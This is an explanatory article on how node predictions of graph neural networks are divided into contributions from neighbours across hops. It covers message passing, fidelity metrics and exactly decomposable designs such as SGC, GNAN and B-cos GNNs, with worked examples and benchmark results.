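# Explaining node predictions in graph neural networks by the contributions of neighbours across hops

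## How a graph neural network classifies a node, and what an explanation of it claims

A graph neural network is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and a set of edges joining some of them. Each node has a list of numbers called its features. In node classification, the network assigns every node to one of several classes, using the node's own features and those of nodes within a few edges of it. An explanation divides a prediction into contributions from parts of the graph, such as a neighbour, an edge, or all the nodes two edges away.

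The usual example is Cora, a network of scientific papers (nodes) linked by citations (edges), where a paper's class is its topic. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, list 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, seven topics and 1,433 features that record each paper's words. They ignore the direction of the citations, so information can pass both ways along a link. The network trains on the features of all papers but the topic labels of only 20 per class, and it predicts the missing topics. When a paper's own words fit two topics about equally well, the papers around it may determine which one the network predicts. The target node is the paper whose predicted topic is being explained, and a k-hop neighbour is a paper whose shortest path to the target has k edges.

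### Message passing and the weight on a neighbour

Most graph neural networks work by message passing. In each layer every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, pools the messages and uses the result to update its own vector. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write the layer in a form that keeps the weight on each message visible. With a sum as the pooling rule it is

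$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(0)}$ is the feature list of node v and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function ψ turns a neighbour's vector into a message, $c_{uv}$ is the weight on that message, and φ updates the node's vector, typically with a learned matrix and a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The node's vector after the last layer is called its embedding. A linear step turns the embedding into one score per class (a logit), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) calls the step that sums the messages AGGREGATE and the update step COMBINE; a mean or a maximum can replace the sum.

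The common networks differ above all in $c_{uv}$. In Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) it is

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}},$$

where $\tilde d$ is the number of a node's edges (its degree) plus one. The extra one stands for a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself that carries its old vector into the update. The graph alone fixes these weights and training leaves them as they are. A neighbour with many links counts for less than a neighbour with few, whatever the two papers are about.

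The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues has no such weights. It adds the neighbours' vectors as they stand, so that $c_{uv} = 1$:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(l)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(l)}\Big).$$

MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and ε is a fixed or learned number that sets how much the node's own vector counts. The formula sums the neighbours' vectors so that the result reflects how many neighbours are relevant. A mean would be the same for one relevant neighbour out of two as for two out of four.

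In the graph attention network (GAT) the weights come out of training. The layer computes a score for each neighbour j of node i and passes the scores through a softmax, so that the weights at each node add up to 1. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, compare the original score with their own revision, GATv2:

$$\text{GAT: } e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big), \qquad \text{GATv2: } e_{ij} = a^\top \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big).$$

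The vector a and the matrix W are learned, the double bar joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The order of operations determines how the weights can rank neighbours. In GAT, the expression inside the bracket splits into a number that depends only on node i plus a number that depends only on node j. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so every node gives the largest weight to whichever of its neighbours has the largest number. If two papers both cite x and y, and GAT weights x above y for one of them, it cannot weight y above x for the other. Brody and colleagues call this static attention. In GATv2, the nonlinearity acts before the two parts merge into a single number, so the ranking can change from one target node to the next. In a GAT network with several attention heads (sets of weights computed side by side),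 each head has the same limit.

A four-paper graph makes the difference concrete. The target t has links to a and b, and a has a further link to c. With self-loops the degrees are 3 for t, 3 for a, 2 for b and 2 for c. Suppose that an attention layer has learned the scores 0, 2 and 1 for t, a and b, and that ε is zero in the GIN. The vectors arriving at t then carry these weights:

| Network | t itself | a | b | What sets the weight |
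|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 | degrees |
| GAT or GATv2 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | learned scores |
| GIN | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |

In the GCN paper, b gets a larger weight than a only because a has one more link. These weights are not themselves contributions to the prediction, because a message close to zero adds almost nothing even with a large weight, and a message can also push the prediction towards a different class.

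### How far information travels

After one layer, the vector of t depends on t and its neighbours a and b. The vector of a now also depends on its neighbour c, so the features of c reach t in the second layer, when t receives the updated vector of a. Each further layer adds one hop, so a network with L layers computes the class of t from the nodes within L hops, its receptive field. The features of nodes farther away cannot affect the prediction, and an explanation that cites those features must be wrong. Edges leading out of the receptive field can still matter in a GCN, because degree normalisation counts them in the degree of the outermost nodes, which changes the weight on those nodes' messages.

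The receptive field is a set of nodes, so it does not record the order in which information moved. Unrolling it into a computation tree shows this order. The target is the root, and each node's children are the node itself (because of the self-loop) and its neighbours, down to depth L. For target t and two layers, the nodes at depth 1 are t, a and b. At depth 2, the children of t are t, a and b, those of a are a, t and c, and those of b are b and t. Each of these eight leaves has one walk to the root, with one edge per layer.

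The edge from a to t occurs twice in this tree, in the second layer leading into the root and in the first layer leading into the copy of t at depth 1. The edge from c to a occurs once. The features of a reach the root by two walks (a to t, then t to itself; or a to itself, then a to t), and those of c by a single walk through a. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, show the same pattern in a two-layer attention network with target node 27, where the edge from neighbour 40 appears twice and the edge from 70 to 40 once. A k-hop neighbour appears only at depth k or deeper, so nearby nodes and edges tend to occur more often than distant ones. Any method that gives each edge a single score must combine that edge's occurrences, while a method that scores walks can keep them separate.

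### Four meanings of "contribution"

The literature uses "contribution" and "importance" for at least four different quantities, which can disagree even when a node has only two neighbours. Suppose neighbour a sends the target node a message of 3 and neighbour b sends it a message of 1, so the total m is 4. Suppose also that the score for the predicted class is 3 − ReLU(3 − m), which equals m when m is below 3 and equals 3 otherwise. The score in this example is therefore 3.

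| Sense of "contribution" | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a sum | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Effect of a small change | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removal | 2 | 0 |
| Average effect over combinations | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The shares come from splitting the score in proportion to the messages, 3 to 1. If the score were m itself, the shares would indisputably be 3 and 1. The flat stretch forces a choice of rule, and proportional splitting is only one option. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "decomposition" for methods that pass the score back layer by layer to the input. These methods differ in the rule they use to split the score.

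The gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each message, measures the effect of a small change. At m = 4 the score is flat, so both slopes are zero, even though the score comes from the two messages. Kakkad and colleagues object to gradient methods for this reason. They argue that sensitivity is a poor measure of importance and fails completely where the output has saturated.

Removal means deleting a message and rerunning the network. Without a, the score falls from 3 to 1, and without b it stays at 3. Perturbation methods work similarly, though many use a mask to weaken edges instead of deleting them. Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change to the graph that alters the predicted class. Removing one message at a time can miss the contributions of redundant neighbours. If both messages were 3, removing either one would leave the score unchanged, so both contributions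 would be zero.

Averaging each neighbour's effect over the different orders in which neighbours can be added solves this problem. Starting from no neighbours, adding neighbour a raises the score by 3, and then adding neighbour b leaves it unchanged. In the other order, b raises the score by 1 and a then raises it by 2. The averages are 2.5 for a and 0.5 for b. These are the Shapley values of cooperative game theory, and they add up to the full score of 3, which the removal effects do not. They take a lot of computation when there are many neighbours, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional one.

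"Paper b contributed nothing" is true if it means that the score would have been the same without b, but false if it means that b never makes a difference. Two methods that rank the same neighbours differently may both be correct, because they may be computing different quantities.

### Whose prediction, and where the explanation comes from

All four quantities concern one prediction for one target, so the explanation is local. A global explanation describes how the model treats a whole class or dataset. For Cora, it might be a rule ("papers with these words and at least two neighbours on the topic go into this class") or a few representative papers. Averaging many local explanations does not always produce a global one, because neighbours' contributions can have opposite signs in different parts of the graph and cancel out.

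A post-hoc explainer works on a trained network and leaves it unchanged. Some post-hoc explainers need only the network's inputs and outputs, while decomposition and gradient methods also need its weights or gradients. A self-explainable network instead outputs an explanation together with its prediction. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, describe the usual design as a detector that selects a subgraph of the input and a classifier that predicts the class from that subgraph alone. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, report that such explanations can have nothing to do with how the network infers its labels, even though the design should ensure that they show what the prediction depends on. Kakkad and colleagues add that built-in interpretability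 often lowers accuracy.

### Faithful, plausible, and the two fidelity scores

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it matches what people expect or have annotated. Suppose a paper on genetic algorithms has links to three other papers on genetic algorithms and to one general survey. A reader asked why the network predicted "genetic algorithms" would point to the three papers. But suppose also that nearly every paper with a link to that survey in the training data belonged to this class, and that the network learned to rely on the survey. Deleting the survey then changes the prediction, while deleting the three papers does not. Listing the three papers would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and the faithful explanation, which lists the survey, would look like a mistake to the reader.

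Benchmarks with planted patterns measure plausibility, since they score how closely an explanation matches the pattern the designers put into the data. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls this score "accuracy". It cautions that the planted pattern only approximates the truth about the model, because nobody knows whether the network makes its predictions in the expected way.

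Faithfulness has to do without an answer key, and the common approach is to intervene on the graph. Let G be the target's receptive field, R the part that the explanation selects and G∖R the rest. Let ŷ be the class that the network predicts on G, and p(ŷ | ·) the probability it gives that class on a given graph. The target node itself always stays in. Deletion fidelity removes the explanation:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus R).$$

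A large value indicates that the prediction needed R. Sufficiency fidelity keeps nothing but the explanation:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-} = p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid R).$$

A Fid− near zero indicates that R alone is enough for the prediction. If the probability is 0.90 on the whole receptive field, 0.35 without R and 0.93 with R alone, Fid+ is 0.55 and Fid− is −0.03. The two scores measure different properties, since either of two redundant neighbours can be sufficient alone while neither is necessary. Comparisons make sense only between explanations of similar size, because an explanation that selects the entire receptive field has a Fid− of exactly zero but is uninformative.

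Published fidelity scores need careful reading because papers define them differently. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* uses signed differences, as above, and also a coarser version that records only whether the predicted class changes. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) averages signed differences and adds a third score, Fid+ minus Fid−. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues take absolute values, so the −0.03 becomes 0.03. This choice can change an average considerably. A rise of 0.2 on one node and a fall of 0.2 on another give a signed mean of zero but an absolute mean of 0.2. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues then rescale the score, so 0.03 becomes a sufficiency of exp(−0.03), or 0.97. Higher sufficiency is better, whereas the ideal Fid− is zero.

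The names of these tests also vary. The benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) calls the two tests "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency", and uses "fidelity" for a separate measure of feature explanations. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) combines the two scores into a single "characterization score". Work on global rules often uses "fidelity" for the share of nodes on which a rule gives the same class as the network, which is more clearly called "rule agreement". Even when the formula is agreed, a fidelity score can mislead, because "removing" an edge can mean different operations inside the network and the reduced graphs may be unlike anything in the training data.

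## Networks in which each neighbour's contribution is exact

If the score in the two-message example had been the plain sum of the messages, proportional shares, removal and averaging over combinations would all have given the same contributions. Some networks are designed to compute a target node's class score as a sum with one term per node. Each term is that node's exact contribution, so it doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. This design limits what a graph neural network can compute, which may reduce accuracy.

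### A network without nonlinear steps

The simplest way to get such a sum is to take the nonlinear steps out of a GCN. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, did this and named the result Simple Graph Convolution (SGC). Without ReLU between them, the learned matrices of all K layers multiply out to a single matrix Θ, and K rounds of mixing among neighbours become a power of one matrix:

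$$\hat Y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(S^K X\,\Theta\big).$$

X holds the features, one row per node, and S holds the GCN's degree-based weights, self-loops included. Since $S^K$ contains nothing to learn, a single calculation before training is enough, and the training itself is ordinary logistic regression. The score of class c at target v, before the softmax, is

$$s_c(v) = \sum_j (S^K)_{vj}\; x_j^\top \theta_c,$$

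where $\theta_c$ is the column of Θ for that class. The product $x_j^\top\theta_c$ is node j's feature score, or what its own features are worth for the class. The factor $(S^K)_{vj}$ is the weight with which node j reaches the target, and it is zero outside the receptive field. Multiplying the two gives node j's contribution.

Take four papers with links v–a, v–b and b–c, where v is the target and the network has two layers. To keep the fractions simple, let each node take the plain average of itself and its neighbours, a variant of SGC's own weights. The feature scores for some class are −1.8 for v, 3.6 for a, 1.8 for b and −0.9 for c. The first layer gives these averages at the three nodes from which v will draw:

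- at v, (−1.8 + 3.6 + 1.8) / 3 = 1.2
- at a, (3.6 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.9
- at b, (1.8 − 1.8 − 0.9) / 3 = −0.3

The second layer averages these at v, so the class score is (1.2 + 0.9 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.6.

We can divide the 0.6 among the papers by following the weights. In the second layer, v takes one third each from v, a and b. The third that comes through v is an average of v, a and b, so each gets 1/9. The third that comes through a splits equally between a and v, so each gets 1/6. The third that comes through b splits equally among b, v and c, so each gets 1/9.

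| Paper | Through v | Through a | Through b | Total weight | Feature score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/9 | 7/18 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| a | 1/9 | 1/6 | 0 | 5/18 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| b | 1/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 4/18 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 2/18 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to 0.6. Each nonzero weight in the middle columns belongs to one walk, so the table also divides the score among walks. Papers a and b are both one hop away, but a has more weight because its only link is to v, so it mixes in less from other papers. The contribution of v itself depends partly on its neighbours, since more than half of its weight (5/18 out of 7/18) comes from features that went out to a or b in the first layer and came back in the second.

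A neighbour's contribution can be further divided among its words. If the 3.6 for paper a is the sum of 2.0 from one word and 1.6 from another, those words contribute 0.56 and 0.44 to the score of v.

A hop total is exact, but it gives only the net effect of the nodes at that distance. The contributions by hop are −0.7 for the target, 1.4 for the one-hop neighbours and −0.1 for the two-hop neighbour. If the feature scores of a and b were 7.2 and −2.7 instead, their contributions would be 2.0 and −0.6, which still add up to 1.4. The hop totals and the class score would stay the same, but b would now count against the class that a supports. With feature scores of 3.6 and −4.5, the contributions would be 1.0 and −1.0, and a chart by hop would show nothing at one hop.

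SGC itself divides by square roots of degrees, as Kipf and Welling's GCN does. In the original example, this raises the weight of a from 0.28 to 0.34 and that of c from 0.11 to 0.14, and leaves those of v and b unchanged. The contributions become −0.70, 1.22, 0.40 and −0.12, and the score becomes 0.80. The weights no longer add up to 1, but the contributions still add up exactly to the score.

These numbers divide the score before the softmax. The probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, so a positive contribution can still lower it. Suppose b adds 0.4 to the score for "genetic algorithms" and 0.9 to the score for "theory". It then shifts the gap between the two scores by 0.5 towards theory. Because the network is linear, this gap can be divided among the nodes as exactly as a single score can. Dividing the gap is usually more useful for explaining why one topic scored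 higher than another.

On citation networks, SGC is about as accurate as a GCN. Wu and colleagues averaged ten runs on each network and found that SGC reached accuracies of 81.0% on Cora, 71.9% on Citeseer and 78.9% on PubMed, compared with 81.4%, 70.9% and 79.0% for their own GCN runs. They attributed the gain on Citeseer to SGC having fewer parameters and so overfitting less. On a graph of 233,000 Reddit posts, SGC reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.9%, compared with 93.7% for FastGCN, a GCN variant that trains on samples of the graph. The full GCN ran out of memory on this graph.

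SGC loses accuracy when the structure of a whole graph matters. Its mean error in predicting properties of molecules in the QM8 dataset was 0.03, against 0.01 for more elaborate networks. On two graph classification datasets, it matched a GCN but did much worse than GIN. Wu and colleagues conclude that a GCN probably owes most of its power to repeated mixing among neighbours. Their results support this better for citation networks, where a paper's neighbours tend to share its topic, than for molecules.

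### Learned curves for features and distance

A linear network gives every word a fixed value per occurrence. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, relax this while keeping the sum. Their Graph Neural Additive Network (GNAN) learns a curve $f_k$ for each feature k, which turns the feature's value into a number, and one further curve ρ for distance. Small neural networks compute both kinds of curve. For one class, the score of target i is

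$$s(i) = \sum_{j} \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\;\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right)\sum_k f_k(x_{jk}),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between i and j, and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance d from the target. The term for node j is its contribution. With several classes, ρ and every $f_k$ have a separate output for each class.

This formula has no message passing, and its outer sum runs over the whole graph, so GNAN has no L-hop limit. Only the learned shape of ρ can make distant nodes unimportant. Dividing by $n_i(d)$ splits the weight for each distance equally among the nodes at that distance. Suppose that ρ is 1 at the target, 0.5 at one hop and 0.2 at two hops, and that the feature curves of v, a, b and c add up to the earlier values of −1.8, 3.6, 1.8 and −0.9. Papers a and b each get half of 0.5, so the contributions are −1.8, 0.9, 0.45 and −0.18, and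 the score is −0.63. The linear network gave paper a more weight than paper b because of its links, but in GNAN only their features can make their contributions differ. A link between a and b would also have no effect on the prediction for v, because it would not change any node's distance from v.

The curves are also a global explanation, because together they make up the whole model. On PubMed, a network of 19,717 diabetes papers in three classes, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues plot the distance curves and find that the model relies mainly on each paper's surroundings. The curve for type 2 diabetes flattens towards zero with distance, while those for type 1 and gestational diabetes end below zero. For these two classes, a word that counts towards the class in a nearby paper therefore counts against it in a distant one. The curve for the word "insulin" is close to zero when the word is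 absent and moves away from zero as the word becomes more frequent.

A complete explanation can be long. With 500 words and three classes, PubMed has 1,500 feature curves, and Cora would have about 10,000.

Only the product of a feature curve and the distance curve ρ has a definite size and sign, so a heatmap of that product by word and distance is safer to read than either curve alone. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, point out that doubling every feature curve and halving ρ leaves every prediction unchanged. So does multiplying both by −1, which turns every feature curve upside down.

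They also object to the score that GNAN assigns to a node when it classifies whole graphs. That score combines the contributions that reach the node from other nodes, so a node whose own features contribute nothing can get 0.5 just because it is next to a node whose features contribute 1. Node classification does not have this problem, because the target is fixed and each term in the sum belongs to the node whose features produced it.

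In experiments by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, GNAN scores within two points of the best competitor on all six node classification datasets and outperforms it on two.

| Dataset | GNAN | Best other network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.1 | 83.1 (GATv2) | −2.0 |
| Citeseer | 75.8 | 77.1 (GIN) | −1.3 |
| PubMed | 86.9 | 88.4 (GraphSAGE) | −1.5 |
| ogb-arxiv | 74.1 | 74.0 (GATv2) | +0.1 |
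| Cornell | 85.7 | 86.0 (FSGNN) | −0.3 |
| Tolokers | 84.5 | 83.8 (GATv2) | +0.7 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for Tolokers, where they measure how well the network ranks nodes (ROC-AUC). GraphSAGE is another message-passing network, and FSGNN keeps features and graph structure separate. GNAN's results have standard deviations of 0.6 to 4.8 points across runs, so several of these differences may be noise. The PubMed figures are well above those of Wu and colleagues, even for ordinary networks, so comparisons make sense only within one paper.

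Each feature curve takes only one feature as input, so two words together can never contribute more than the sum of their separate contributions. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (2025) warns that GNAN may do badly where such combinations are crucial, and proposes a version that feeds groups of features into a joint function. In that version, the score is still a sum over nodes, but it can no longer be divided among the features within a group.

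### The distance curve and homophily

Whether neighbours are useful depends on homophily, which is how often linked nodes share labels. Homophily is high in Cora because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. If GNAN's distance curve reflects the data, it should give much of the weight to neighbours close to the target when homophily is high, and depend little on distance when homophily is low.

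In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Graph Neural Additive Networks for Multi-Label Node Classification* (Delft University of Technology), Vlas (2026) trained GNAN on two graphs whose nodes can have several labels at once. DBLP links 28,702 authors by co-authorship and has four research areas as labels. PCG links 3,233 proteins and has 15 labels. Homophily, defined as the average overlap between the labels of linked nodes, is 0.76 in DBLP and 0.17 in PCG. Vlas trained GNAN three times on each graph, with a different node split each time, and divided the size of the distance curve at every hop by its size at the target. Rescaling the curves does not change this ratio.

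| | DBLP (high homophily) | PCG (low homophily) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at one hop relative to the target | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Share of influence within two hops | 78% | 35% |
| Correlation of the curve between training runs | 1.00 | −0.26 |
| Average precision, GNAN | 0.850 | 0.160 |
| Average precision, GCN | 0.893 | 0.210 |
| Average precision, features only | 0.350 | 0.148 |

On DBLP the curve falls steeply, reaches almost zero by six hops and is the same in every run. On PCG it is nearly flat and differs from run to run. By the formula, all one-hop neighbours share the 0.46, although the thesis describes it as the weight of a single neighbour. If an author has five co-authors, each of them would therefore get about 0.09 of the weight on the author's own features.

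Average precision measures how well a model ranks the nodes that have a label above those that do not. GNAN's average precision is lower than a GCN's by 0.043 on DBLP and 0.050 on PCG. Vlas took the GCN scores from a published benchmark and did not tune GNAN, so the true gap may be smaller. Vlas also writes that GNAN beats GraphSAGE on DBLP, but the scores reported in the thesis are 0.850 for GNAN and 0.868 for GraphSAGE.

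Another test was whether the features with the largest curves matter to the predictions. Setting the top ten to zero lowered average precision on DBLP by 0.40, while setting ten random features to zero lowered it by 0.016. On PCG, both drops were 0.003.

Vlas concludes that the distance curve adapts to homophily. Two graphs are weak evidence for this, because DBLP and PCG also differ in size, density, number of labels and quality of features. Vlas leaves the planned experiments with adjustable homophily to future work. On PCG, GNAN also barely outperforms a model that ignores the graph, so its curve may be flat because it learned very little.

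Low homophily does not always put GNAN at a disadvantage, either. In both Cornell and Tolokers, from the earlier table, linked nodes often have different labels. On Cornell, a small network of 183 web pages, GNAN is almost ten points ahead of the best message-passing network, GraphSAGE, which scores 75.9. A likely reason is that GNAN can shrink the weight on neighbours or make it negative, whereas a network that repeatedly averages neighbours cannot easily undo the mixing.

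The three PCG runs also show that an explanation can be exact for a network without being reliable about the data. Each curve describes its own trained network exactly, and the networks have similar precision, but the curves are uncorrelated. Anyone who read a curve as a finding about proteins would get a different finding from each run.

### A linear map computed afresh for each input

Both designs so far keep nodes from interacting, in that the features of b cannot change what the features of a are worth. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, allow such interactions and still obtain contributions that add up exactly. They start from a GIN, which sums the vectors of a node and its neighbours, and replace the small neural network that follows with B-cos transforms. For an input vector s and a learned weight vector ŵ of length 1, the transform is

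$$f(s) = |\cos(s,\hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^\top s.$$

The cosine measures how well the input aligns with the weights, and the designer chooses B. At B = 1, the first factor disappears and the transform is linear. With a larger B, the output is small unless the alignment is good, which makes the transform nonlinear without a ReLU.

In a small example, a target t has features (1, 0) and its neighbours p and q have features (2, 1) and (0, 3). The three vectors sum to s = (3, 4), which has length 5. With ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, $\hat w^\top s$ is 3 and the cosine between ŵ and s is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The dot product of s with the fixed vector (0.6, 0) gives the same output, and it splits into contributions of 0.6 from t, 1.2 from p and 0 from q.

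Every layer works this way. Given its input, a B-cos transform amounts to multiplication by a matrix, and adding up neighbours is linear already. Groß and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the matrices multiply through to one large matrix, so that the output is

$$\hat y = W(X, A)\,x,$$

where x lists the features of all nodes and A records the edges. Each entry of W times the matching feature is that feature's contribution to one output, and a node's contribution is the sum over its features. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to calculate all of them. The equation holds for every input without approximation, though W changes whenever the features or edges do. In SGC, by contrast, the matrix Θ stays the same for every target and every graph.

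A feature whose value is zero contributes nothing, whatever W is, which can be a problem when zero is meaningful. For images, Groß and colleagues therefore give the network both the brightness of each region and one minus the brightness, so that dark regions can contribute too.

More than one division can add up to the output. The vector (0.216, 0.288) times the sum (3, 4) also gives 1.8, and it would assign 0.22 to t, 0.72 to p and 0.86 to q. That vector is also a function of the input. Groß and colleagues acknowledge a related point, that an ordinary ReLU network also has an input-dependent linear form. They argue that the weights in the B-cos version have a meaning because training pushes them to line up with the inputs that matter for the task. This argument is unnecessary for a truly linear network, because only one fixed matrix gives the right output for all inputs.

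The drop in accuracy depends on the dataset. The F1 scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are averages over five runs with B = 2. The ordinary networks are GINs, or the GIN variant for graphs with edge features.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary network | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | node classification | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| NCI1 | graph classification | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| MolHIV | graph classification | 0.79 | 0.73 |
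| MNIST-75sp | graph classification | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| BA-2Motif | graph classification | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | graph classification | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Scores on the two molecular screening datasets fall by 0.08 and 0.06. The gain on MNIST-75sp, where the graphs are handwritten digits cut into regions, may be smaller than it looks, because a second set of results in the paper gives the ordinary network 0.89 to 0.90. In a separate test on NCI1 that varied B, F1 was 0.58 at B = 1, where the network is fully linear, and 0.70 at B = 2. The nonlinear step that SGC drops therefore matters for molecules.

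To test the explanations, Groß and colleagues used the three datasets in which they know which nodes determine the class. In BA-2Motif, for instance, the class depends on whether a random graph contains a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle. If the pattern has k nodes, they take the k nodes with the largest contributions and divide the number that are also in the pattern by the number of distinct nodes in the two sets combined. Finding four of five nodes scores 4/6, or 0.67. They compared the explanations with those from GNNExplainer, which fits a mask over the edges; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the features grow from zero to their actual values; and GSAT, a self-explainable network.

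| Dataset | B-cos | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

B-cos explanations also took about 1 millisecond per graph, against 60 to 80 for integrated gradients and around 300 for GNNExplainer. Groß and colleagues note that the large lead in overlap is only a lead in plausibility. The comparison also involves different networks, not just different explanation methods. Integrated gradients and GNNExplainer were applied to an ordinary GIN, which may rely on nodes outside the pattern more than the B-cos network does. If so, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the GIN would score lower.

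None of these explanation tests involves node classification. The only node-level dataset is PATTERN, a set of artificial graphs of about 119 nodes each, where the network must find the members of a hidden group. PATTERN has no record of which neighbours should matter, so Groß and colleagues used it only to measure accuracy. Their equation applies to single nodes as well as whole graphs, but nobody has yet shown that the contributions it gives for a paper in a citation network are informative. The design also requires sums over neighbours, and Groß and colleagues leave attention weights to future work.

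### Exact contributions and the effect of removal

None of the three designs shows how the score would change if an edge were removed. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues say that the contributions in their own successor to GNAN, which scores recurring subgraphs, reconstruct the output exactly but are not the causal effects of deleting a subgraph.

In the linear example, b and c together contribute 0.3, but cutting the edge v–b raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9. The cut changes the degrees and therefore, as Di Mauro and colleagues stress, the weights on the remaining messages. The contribution of b is the exact amount, 0.4, by which the score would fall if only the features of b became zero and the graph stayed the same. In GNAN, cutting the same edge would double the contribution of a from 0.9 to 1.8, because a would be the only one-hop neighbour left.

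A neighbour's B-cos contribution does not even show how the output would change if only that neighbour's features were set to zero. Neighbour q contributed 0 to the output of 1.8, but its features lengthened the sum in a direction orthogonal to the weights, which lowered the cosine that scales every contribution. Setting q's features to zero changes the sum to (3, 1), which raises the cosine from 0.6 to 0.95 and the output to 2.85.

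## Relevance of walks and layers in ordinary networks

An ordinary GCN or GIN applies nonlinear functions such as ReLU between its layers, so its class score is not a sum with one fixed term per node. A post-hoc explainer can still find contributions by working backwards from the target node's score through the layers to the input features. Some explainers propagate gradients, and others propagate shares of the score.

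### Gradients and random walks

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (a different paper from the one on GIN), measure how far the target's embedding would move if another node's features changed slightly. They define the influence of node u on target v as

$$I(v,u) = \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{v,i}}{\partial h^{(0)}_{u,j}} \right| .$$

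The embedding of v and the features of u are both lists of numbers, so there is one slope for each pair of an embedding entry and a feature entry. The influence of u on v is the sum of the absolute values of these slopes. Dividing each node's influence on v by the total over all nodes gives shares that add up to 1.

Xu and colleagues prove that the expected share of node u is the probability that a random walk starting at the target ends at u. The walk takes one step per layer, each time choosing with equal probability among the current node and its neighbours. In the earlier four-paper graph, with links v–a, v–b and b–c, a two-step walk from v ends at v, a, b and c with probabilities 7/18, 5/18, 4/18 and 2/18. These are also the weights in the linear example.

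The proof uses the chain rule to write the derivative as a sum over all walks between u and v. Each walk's term is the product of the averaging weights, the learned matrices, and the on/off states of the ReLUs along the walk. All nodes share the same matrices. If every walk is also equally likely to have all its ReLUs on, the terms differ only in their averaging weights, whose product is the probability of the walk.

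The result therefore assumes that the network averages over neighbours and that every path through the neurons is active with the same probability. It holds almost unchanged with a GCN's usual degree weights. The assumption about the ReLUs is much stronger, because in a trained network they respond to the features, so a paper's words can block some walks but not others. The proof also averages the slopes over the ReLU states before taking their size, whereas the definition takes the size first. Xu and colleagues found that influence in trained GCNs looked similar to random walks from the same nodes, but they based this on example plots.

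Even though the result is approximate, it is a reason to read charts of influence by hop with care, since influence can fall with distance purely because of the graph's shape. In a densely linked region, a random walk spreads over almost every node within a few steps, while in a tree-like region it stays near its start. Two targets in the same network can therefore have very different hop profiles for reasons unrelated to their topics. Xu and colleagues responded with "jumping knowledge" networks, in which the last step can draw on the output of every layer, so each node can rely on shorter or longer walks. On Cora, the best of these networks had six layers and an accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 88.2% for the best GCN, which had two layers.

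Influence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a neighbour supports the predicted class or counts against it. Multiplying each feature by the slope of the class score with respect to that feature gives a signed value. This product is the feature's exact contribution in a linear network, but it is zero wherever a nonlinear score has levelled off, even if the feature contributed to the score.

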